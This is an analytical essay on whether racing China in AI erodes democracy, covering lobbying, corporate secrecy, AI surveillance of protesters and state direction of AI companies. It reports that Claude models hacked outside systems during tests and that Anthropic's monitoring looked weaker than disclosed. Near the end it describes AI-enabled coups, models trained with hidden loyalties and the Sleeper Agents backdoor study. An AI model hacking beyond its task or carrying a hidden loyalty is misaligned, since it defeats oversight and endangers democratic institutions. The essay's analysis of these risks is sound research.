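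These measures intrude, mostly on business records, and a careless customer check could grow into broader surveillance. But they differ in kind from monitoring the population, and they can come with more democratic oversight. For example, the same list would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional committees within 30 days about any export licence it grants for a blacklisted buyer.

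### Using China to defeat domestic rules

A democracy in a race can also lose some of its protections without any new security measure, if companies use fear of China to defeat rules they dislike for other reasons. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute traces how this argument became standard. In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security risks of antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce later cited the race with China to oppose a federal privacy bill.

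Opponents of AI regulation have also invoked the race with China. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group with funding from Meta ran advertisements about the race, and its head used the same argument against state AI laws.

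These cases show that lobbyists use the argument, but they don't show that it decides votes. The Biden administration rejected it in a 2021 executive order on competition, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. China is also an awkward example for the lobbyists, since Beijing has fined Alibaba and Tencent under its own antitrust rules and has passed data protection laws. Those laws don't restrain the Chinese state much, but Chinese companies can't use personal data as freely as American lobbyists say they can.

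The argument could sometimes be correct. A safety test that delayed every American model by a year would erase most of the current lead, whereas a limit on selling location data would barely reduce it. The lobbyists rarely estimate the delay, though their argument depends on it. Following their argument would also mean less state direction, since the government would support companies without restraining them.

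### Which measures winning requires

To compete, a developer has to keep its model weights and most valuable methods secret, and it will need the government's help if Chinese intelligence makes stealing them a top priority. That need for secrecy justifies vetting and monitoring the people who handle them, but not hiding safety test results, government contracts or the rules for official access to models, because an adversary can't build a frontier model from any of these.

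On present evidence, competing does not require mass surveillance. The measured benefit of surveillance is modest and was measured in an industry that sells it. A shortage of chips, not of data, holds China back.

Competing requires state direction only in a weak form, such as common security standards, help from the intelligence agencies and perhaps priority for scarce supplies. The case for a government takeover would be stronger if Beijing pooled its chips for a crash programme, or if investigators found that China was using stolen model weights to close the gap. Even then, advocates of a takeover would have to show that a merged project would be faster than competing companies, whereas Aschenbrenner mostly argues that it would be safer.

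## What secrecy does to democratic control of AI

Frontier developers can't compete without hiding their model weights and best methods. How much this weakens democratic control depends on how much else they and the government hide, and on who is still allowed to see what is hidden.

Democratic control works only if people outside a decision learn about it while they can still change it. They can then force a correction through an election, a lawsuit, a budget vote or published criticism. Voters can't punish a decision they have never heard of, and legislators can't cut the budget of a programme they don't know exists. Outside scientists can't repeat a hidden safety test or check it for flaws. People with access to the secret can still object, but there are few of them, they often owe that access to the officials they would be criticising, and they aren't allowed to raise the objection anywhere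 else.

Secrecy can leave courts just as helpless. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000 one engineer's daughter found a declassified copy. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields, and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The officials may have sincerely feared a leak, but no judge had checked whether they were protecting a secret or hiding negligence.

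### Who knew about the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and Congress funded it knowing almost nothing about it. The War Department hid the money in broad budget lines such as "expediting production". In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House what the money was for, and in June he told four senators. By then he had told seven of the 531 members of Congress. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in May 1945, after one of them pressed for an explanation of the spending.

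Harry Truman nearly learned of the atomic bomb project in 1943, when he led a Senate committee investigating waste in war production and his staff became curious about an enormous plant in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb thirteen days after he became president. By then, Soviet intelligence had known about the project for years. Katzke and Futerman cite the leaks as evidence that no AI project could be perfectly secure either.

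An even smaller group made the decisions. In 1941 President Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for himself and five others: the vice president, Stimson, the Army chief of staff and two science administrators. In the spring of 1945 a committee under Stimson, which included no sitting member of Congress, advised Truman to use the bomb on Japan without warning. In July about 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first rejected detailed public surrender terms. They had to send the petition through the Army, and Truman apparently never saw it.

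An open debate might still have led to the atomic bombings of Japan, since 85% of Americans approved of them in a Gallup poll in August 1945. The government also had good reason to keep a weapons project secret during a world war. The stronger evidence against secrecy comes from the years after the war.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of nuclear technology to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, whereas other information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. This applied even to data that a private scientist had worked out alone, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call such information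 "born secret". The penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could be death.

Secrecy by default encourages officials to withhold documents, because they take the blame if a released document helps an enemy but don't get into trouble for keeping one secret.

Secrecy also makes abuse easy to hide. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how much of it the body retained. Most of the patients did not know what they were being given. In April 1947 an AEC official told staff to classify documents about human experiments if they might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits, neither of which had anything to do with the Soviet Union.

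Congress gave private companies access to much of the reactor technology in 1954 because it wanted a nuclear power industry. The plutonium experiments didn't become widely known until 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients. The Energy Department then began releasing old records and disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. Bomb designs are still secret, as they should be, but information that embarrassed officials also stayed secret for more than 40 years, while information that industry needed came out within eight.

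Elections continued through all this, and reporters and officials eventually exposed the abuses, though too late for most of the patients. Secrecy took one important area of policy out of democratic control for decades but did not destroy American democracy, so the nuclear record supports a limited form of premise 3.

### What the public can't see about AI

No "born secret" rule covers AI. Most of the secrecy comes from companies, which decide for themselves what to publish. They also use their newest models internally before outsiders can examine them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5.

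Releasing a model lets outsiders check the company's claims about it. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because Opus 4.6 had been on the market for some time, METR had tested it, and nobody had reported it automating a key field of research. Most of that evidence doesn't exist for a model that stays inside the company.

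A public safety report can leave out evidence that would change how readers judge a company's safeguards. For METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic claimed that misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers didn't intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

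The withheld examples didn't change the overall verdict that risk was low. But the public version made monitoring look better than it was, and monitoring will matter more with each stronger model if limited capability is keeping the risk low. The public knows about the problem because Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact the review.

The following month Anthropic withheld more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February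 to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions had hidden nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was true, but it sounded more reassuring than the figures behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

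Voters and legislators need this evidence. Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow the industry down was that research is accelerating, and Congress can't judge his proposal well without knowing by how much. But Anthropic has a plausible reason for the redactions. Unlike safety results, evidence on why research is speeding up may reveal a lot to a rival about how to build a better model.

Government contracts hide other decisions from the public. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, without publishing the full terms. Whether the military could use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons became a public question in early 2026 only because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over it. If they had settled it privately, either way, most voters would never have known there was a decision to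 make.

When Congress does hear about a problem, it may have only the company's account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. In it, Anthropic said that incidents of Claude hacking outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

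### Overseers who can see the secrets

Defenders of secrecy can accept all of this and still say that publication is the wrong remedy. Publishing model weights would give them to the rival the democracy is trying to beat. Instead of the weights, voters need someone they can trust to inspect the laboratory for them. Democracies already use cleared committees and inspectors to oversee spies and nuclear weapons.

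The 1946 Act set up such a body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Few committees have had better access, but its members came to share the AEC's ambitions. In 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied hard for the bomb, and Truman approved the work in January 1950 after a debate held almost entirely in secret. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after years of complaints that it promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee.

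The Senate Intelligence Committee, created after the Church Committee's investigation of the intelligence agencies, has a mixed record. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001, and concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about how brutal the methods were and how well they worked. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014, and the next year Congress restricted interrogators across the government to methods in the Army's manual. This was effective oversight, but it came years after the programme had ended, and the CIA did not tell most of the committee's members about the programme until 2006.

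Legislators can't always stop a secret programme, even when they learn of it in time. Ron Wyden, a senator on the same committee, learned from classified briefings that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. He warned in 2011 that people would be angry when they found out how the government was interpreting the law, but he couldn't tell them what it was doing. Edward Snowden leaked the programme in 2013. Within two years an appeals court had found it unlawful and Congress had voted to end it.

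Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside each frontier AI company with access like an employee's. His precedent is the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks, which is a good precedent but a sobering one. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had seen many of the weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough. Supervisory findings are confidential, so depositors had no way of knowing about them.

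Those supervisors at least had legal power over the bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is understaffed and has too many friends in the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR researchers this access to its internal systems in October, but the arrangement was still voluntary.

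Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and preparing for outside review has already led the company to discover a mistake. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material to share with METR, the company found transcripts its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

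So evaluators can find what a company has missed, but they can't make it act, and in November they couldn't show anyone else their best evidence. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Such a law could also let evaluators show a cleared congressional committee the evidence a company had redacted, without the company's consent. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other AI developers, a concern that doesn't directly apply to legislators.

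## What AI surveillance does to political freedom

A frightened government may adopt mass surveillance even though competing with China doesn't require it. Officials could then use what they learn to punish or obstruct their opponents. People who think the government is watching may also stop reading, speaking or protesting before anyone punishes them.

### Collecting was cheap, reading was expensive

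*AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts a woman under surveillance reports where she went, whom she met and what she bought, while one who spies on her hides a microphone and reports what she said. Phones, credit cards and websites have already automated surveillance, but spying stayed expensive because someone had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them.

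Language models can now monitor conversations in place of human listeners. They can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. They make mistakes, as human listeners do, but a government can run millions of copies. The government can also search old recordings to find out who discussed a subject last month, whose instructions other people pass on, or who is planning to attend a protest.

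*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* explains the change in terms of cost. If the police reviewed the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder, they would spend most of their time, and the public's money, on people with no connection to the crime. That expense has protected people the police had no reason to suspect, but it protects them much less if a model can do the same review for a small fraction of the cost.

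### From a weather app to a list of opponents

An agency that wants to know who in a city opposes the government could start by buying location data. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes the supply chain. A weather app, for example, asks for a phone's location, and a data broker pays the app's developer to include code that passes the location on. An app that auctions advertising space may also send the phone's coordinates and advertising ID to many potential buyers, and even the losing bidders can keep them. Larger brokers combine data from many such suppliers. One of them, Venntel, has marketed data from hundreds of millions of devices, and its customers have included Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

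The location data comes with an advertising ID instead of a name, but a phone's location at night and during working hours is often enough to identify its owner. The agency could then find the phones that were near an opposition rally and have a language model summarise each owner's views from their public posts.

Recordings of public conversations could add to these files. Software would transcribe speech from street microphones and match the voices, or faces from nearby cameras, to names. Amodei warned in January that AI could make such recordings useful because they could all be "transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated" (quoted in Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *The age of spying*). The result would be a searchable list of residents, sorted by political attitude.

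There is no public evidence that an American agency has built this whole system, but there is demand for parts of it. The Atlantic reported, in an article Yank-Jacobs cites, that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude on data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and search queries, and that this was one cause of its dispute with Anthropic.

### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches. To tap a phone call or bug a home, the police normally need a warrant, which requires convincing a judge that they have probable cause. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court extended this protection to short periods of phone location data. After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police used a "geofence warrant" to make Google identify phones near the building, and obtained about two hours of the suspect's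 movements. The government argued that this was not a search because the period was short and the suspect had chosen to share his location with Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the Court ruled 6–3 that it was a search. The Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

*Chatrie* involved data that police demanded from a company. Resch writes that no court has directly decided whether an agency also conducts a search when it buys similar data from a broker, and agencies have kept buying it. The FBI told the Senate in 2026 that it still buys such data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

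Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that the decision undermines the practice of agencies buying data, since it makes little sense for a payment to cancel a constitutional protection. They don't expect the courts to settle this soon, partly because agencies buy the data in secret, so few people can find out that they have something to challenge. In September, the intelligence agencies published their first report on the commercial data they acquire. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to require the same openness from federal law enforcement.

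Conversations and movements in public have less protection. Federal wiretap law covers a spoken conversation only if the speakers can reasonably expect privacy, which people talking on a street corner often can't. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes two conflicting sets of court decisions. Those from the 1960s to the 1990s generally give people little privacy in public spaces, while more recent ones deal with long-term digital tracking. Laperruque and Ringrose say *Chatrie* left open questions about licence-plate readers, drones and the use of facial recognition to identify everyone at a protest.

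American law is strictest about the last step, sorting people by their politics. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for their opinions. But someone who merely feels inhibited by surveillance may not be able to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's monitoring of lawful political activity because the plaintiffs showed no harm more specific than a chilling effect.

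An agency could therefore gather most of the material legally, or at least without a clear prohibition. The clearest prohibition applies to the finished list, which outsiders are unlikely to see.

### When repression needs fewer people

Before AI, a state that wanted to know what its citizens thought needed a huge staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 170,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. The state had to pay, persuade or frighten these employees and informers, and could still watch only some citizens closely.

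The Stasi also had to rely on the people who worked for it. People who work for a repressive state can warn a friend, leak a document or refuse an order. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition by then, but the state could not use that knowledge without people willing to act on it.

A government that uses AI to read messages can pay fewer people to do it. Fewer employees would then know about a secret programme, so fewer could expose it as Snowden did, and a model trained to obey wouldn't alert anyone. The government would still need people to make arrests, at least until robots could. But if it spots a protest's organisers early, it may need to detain only a dozen people, which takes far fewer willing police officers than confronting a crowd of 70,000.

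### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some evidence suggests that AI already helps a government suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched local police contracts for facial recognition with 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 that they classed as protests, demands or threats. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

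It was harder to show that the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy more of this technology in places with more unrest, so a simple comparison might suggest that it causes protests. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather to identify local conditions that predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

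A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of protest-prone weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which fits the idea that police had enough footage but too little capacity to analyze it. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs.

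The study's estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and its data on unrest comes from news reports in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The results may not carry over to a democracy, because facial recognition is much more frightening where the police can detain people for protesting. But the study covers a technology that recognises people mostly after they have turned up at a protest. A language model that reads private messages could find them while they are still planning it.

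### Reading less after Snowden

Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people who are in no danger of arrest. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, including "jihad" and "car bomb", before and after June 2013, when Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American online surveillance (The Washington Times, 2016). Reading the articles was legal, but traffic fell by nearly 30%, and by even more for the topics that people in a survey considered most sensitive (Citizen Lab, *Chilling Effects*, 2016).

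Interest in terrorism might have been falling anyway, especially after the Boston Marathon bombing raised it in April. But traffic to articles about government security forces fell much less over the same period, according to Lincoln Daily News, which makes a general loss of interest less likely. The same report mentions earlier research that found a drop of only 5% in Google searches for sensitive terms, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

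Later experiments have tested the effect more directly. In 2016 the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity. Among people who considered the monitoring justified, the reminder made those who thought they held a minority view less willing to speak up. In a 2024 experiment by Kiley Seymour and colleagues, 24 people under video surveillance noticed faces faster than 30 people who were not being watched. This suggests that surveillance affects people involuntarily, but noticing faces faster is very different from deciding to stay home from a protest.

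People may also get used to surveillance. In a 2023 Pew poll that Yank-Jacobs cites, 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, but 61% doubted that anything they did would make a difference. Resigned people might go back to reading what they like, so the chilling effect could fade. They might also stop objecting when the government collects more data.

### Surveillance of critics in democracies

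In the United States, the most prominent recent cases involve immigration enforcement. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reported that by July 2025 ICE was using facial recognition designed for the border to identify people on city streets, including protesters. *How the AI Surveillance Dragnet Is Powering Mass Deportation* (Ozturk, 2026) reported that deportation efforts increasingly relied on surveillance tools.

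A series of lawsuits accuses the government of watching its critics as well as migrants:

- In June 2026 The Intercept (2026) sued for records of an alleged Department of Homeland Security database of protesters.
- In July, as Wilkins (2026), in *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*, reported, plaintiffs accused the department of illegally collecting personal data on people who documented ICE operations.
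- In September the campaign group Common Cause accused federal agencies of illegally surveilling and intimidating peaceful observers, according to Joffe-Block (2026), in *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country*.
- In November the American Civil Liberties Union sued over grand jury subpoenas that it says the administration used to identify anonymous critics of ICE, as told in Common Dreams' *ACLU Sues Over Secretive Trump Administration Effort to 'Unmask' Online ICE Critics* (2026).

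Another First Amendment suit concerns two ICE units that monitor public social media posts. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a document that says users can opt out by not posting. People who opt out this way are censoring themselves.

These are allegations, and some of the methods, such as subpoenas, are much older than AI. The cases also have little to do with China. They support premise 3, that surveillance damages the values at stake, but not premise 2, that racing leads to surveillance, because a democracy that stayed out of the race could still build such a system. They do suggest that a tool adopted for one purpose can spread to others, as border facial recognition did. An agency that bought AI surveillance to catch Chinese spies could also start using it for other purposes.

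People don't always give in to the threat of surveillance. Hungary's government in 2025 was elected, but many political scientists no longer considered it fully democratic. That March it banned Pride marches and authorised the police to identify participants with facial recognition. The Pride march in Budapest that June was the country's largest ever, and the police later said they would not fine anyone for attending. But the marchers were part of a large crowd and risked only a small fine, so they had less to fear than a few protesters facing prison would.

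### Surveillance under warrants

Defenders of surveillance reply that a democracy can use the same technology as an autocracy without becoming one. An American judge who approves a wiretap doesn't work for the police and has to see evidence against a particular person. The defendant can contest the wiretap at trial, reporters can investigate, and voters can replace the officials responsible. In China the Communist Party controls both the police and the courts. The lawsuits against ICE partly support this view, since nobody in Xinjiang could hope to win a similar case.

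Some surveillance is also necessary, because a government that monitored nothing would be easy to steal from. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into major phone companies. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using Claude to carry out most of an attack on about 30 organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state.

But a government does not need a record of citizens' political opinions to counter either threat. Anthropic found the attackers by looking for suspicious activity on its own service. The Salt Typhoon hackers also reached systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, so a large store of intercepted conversations could help the rival it was meant to defeat.

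Surveillance under warrants is different from China's, but only as long as agencies can't avoid seeking a judge's approval. At present they can avoid it by buying data or by searching material they collected for another purpose. Techdirt's *section 702* describes how the National Security Agency collects the communications of foreigners overseas, and the FBI can then search for and read Americans' side of them without a warrant. The law behind this lapsed in June, though collection that a court had already approved may continue into 2027. Warrants would have to cover purchases and searches as well as collection, because agencies can use a language model to run an unlimited number of new searches on an old database.

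Courts also need to act faster, or get help from people who can. *Chatrie* took seven years to get from the robbery to the Supreme Court, and by then Google had stopped keeping the location data on its servers. An agency with AI could compile files on millions of people in far less time. Independent inspectors with access to a log of every search could catch this early, but that would help only if officials obeyed the courts once the inspectors reported it.

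A law could also require a named official to approve each search of Americans' data. That would slow some urgent investigations. But mass searches would again take a lot of staff time, and many people would know about them and could refuse to take part.

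## How state direction of AI companies can concentrate power

Officials can stop a mass search by refusing to run it, and so can a company by refusing to supply the AI model. State direction makes it harder for companies to refuse. This direction can take many forms, from ordinary contracts to a single national project. Since 2025 the US government has tried or threatened most of the forms in between, often for reasons unrelated to China.

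### Contracts and share stakes

A contract is easier to refuse than other forms of state direction, because a company that dislikes the terms can give up the money. In May 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the agreements by military strength in general, saying they made the US military the "premier AI-enabled fighting force".

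When a government has eight AI suppliers, one company's refusal may only delay it, since a programme to sort citizens by their politics needs just one willing company. But a refusal can alert the public, and having several suppliers means that no single chief executive has leverage over the armed forces.

Owning shares in a company gives the government influence from inside it, and a company would find it hard to refuse a part-owner that is also its customer and regulator. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion in chipmaking grants into about 10% of Intel. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, but two weeks earlier Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his ties to Chinese companies. China was also part of the justification for the stake. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that the United States couldn't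 depend on chips from Taiwan, so close to the Chinese coast. Trump has also been interested in federal stakes in the major AI companies, according to Puresource News, a small outlet.

### Orders and licences

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The "DX rating" that the US-China Commission wanted for AI supplies gives an order the highest priority. The government can also use the Act to demand information. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs and their safety tests, mainly for safety and national security. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act could force a company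 to change its product or only to sell the existing one. A company can't just turn down a valid order and forgo the payment, because wilful disobedience can bring up to a year in prison.

Licensing would let the government decide whether a company may release a model. The United States has moved towards this without a law. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The same month Trump called off signing an order on model reviews. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported. The version he signed in June shortened the review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). It gave the government no authority to block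 a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The voluntary system soon became stricter. By the end of June the White House was pressing for limits on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) called an abrupt change of policy. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

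In September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

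*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In October the administration still hadn't published the framework behind it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Secret criteria make a licensing system easier to abuse. An official could hold up a model because its developer had refused some unrelated request, and the developer would struggle to prove that was the reason.

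The contest with China did not produce this system and at first held it back. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change in the administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The strongest control over AI companies that Washington has adopted so far came mostly from fear of what American models could do, which weakens premise 2, that racing brings about security measures, at least for state direction.

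### One national project

A single national project would merge the leading developers' researchers, chips and models. The nearest American example is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to bring AI into government science. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that 24 technology companies attended its first official meeting. In his order, Trump described a race for global technology dominance and compared the effort's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, so competition was the stated reason. But unlike in a single national project, the companies remain separate and still compete with each other.

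In a real merger, a researcher who objected to an order could resign, but she would have no rival frontier developer to join. Nobody outside the project would have an equally capable model to check its work or defend against it. The merger would thus create the single set of controllers that Katzke and Futerman assumed.

### Three ways to take power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such controllers might seize power. It argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

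One way state direction of AI companies can concentrate power is by giving a leader AI that is openly loyal to him. A president could insist that military AI put his commands above the law, and the armed forces, afraid of falling behind a rival, could rush to use it without proper safeguards. Even without robot soldiers, loyal AI in the civil service could watch and censor opponents and look for legal pretexts to prosecute them, until elections no longer threatened the leader.

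The danger of hidden loyalties comes mainly from inside AI companies. A chief executive could have a model trained to appear lawful while secretly serving him. If AI did most of the company's research, he could tell it to build the same loyalty into each new generation of models, and few human employees would be there to notice. An army might eventually buy these models.

There is some evidence that a model can hide such behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a behaviour triggered by a date is much simpler than a loyalty that must survive years of military testing and use.

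The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives keep the best systems to themselves, perhaps citing security. They could use them to design weapons, hack military networks and plan strategy. They wouldn't have to defeat the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

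State direction could reduce some of these dangers and increase others. Government testing could expose a hidden loyalty in a model that a company's staff had missed or deliberately put there. But a government that can order companies to remove their models' limits could more easily get AI that is loyal to its leader, and a national project would concentrate access to AI. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary.

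The argument is about what AI could make possible, and nobody has carried out a coup this way. It depends on how much governments and their armed forces delegate to AI. Robots still need people to repair them and supply them with ammunition, and those people could refuse. But a plotter would benefit if a coup required the cooperation of a few hundred people instead of tens of thousands.

### When soldiers and officials refuse

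Coups have failed because people refused to cooperate, even after the plotters had taken the capital. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, one of the commanders, later testified that he had been ordered to drag legislators out, and that he had told reinforcements to stop before they crossed a bridge. Within hours, the legislators voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. The soldiers' hesitation and delay were enough to let the vote happen, without a mutiny.

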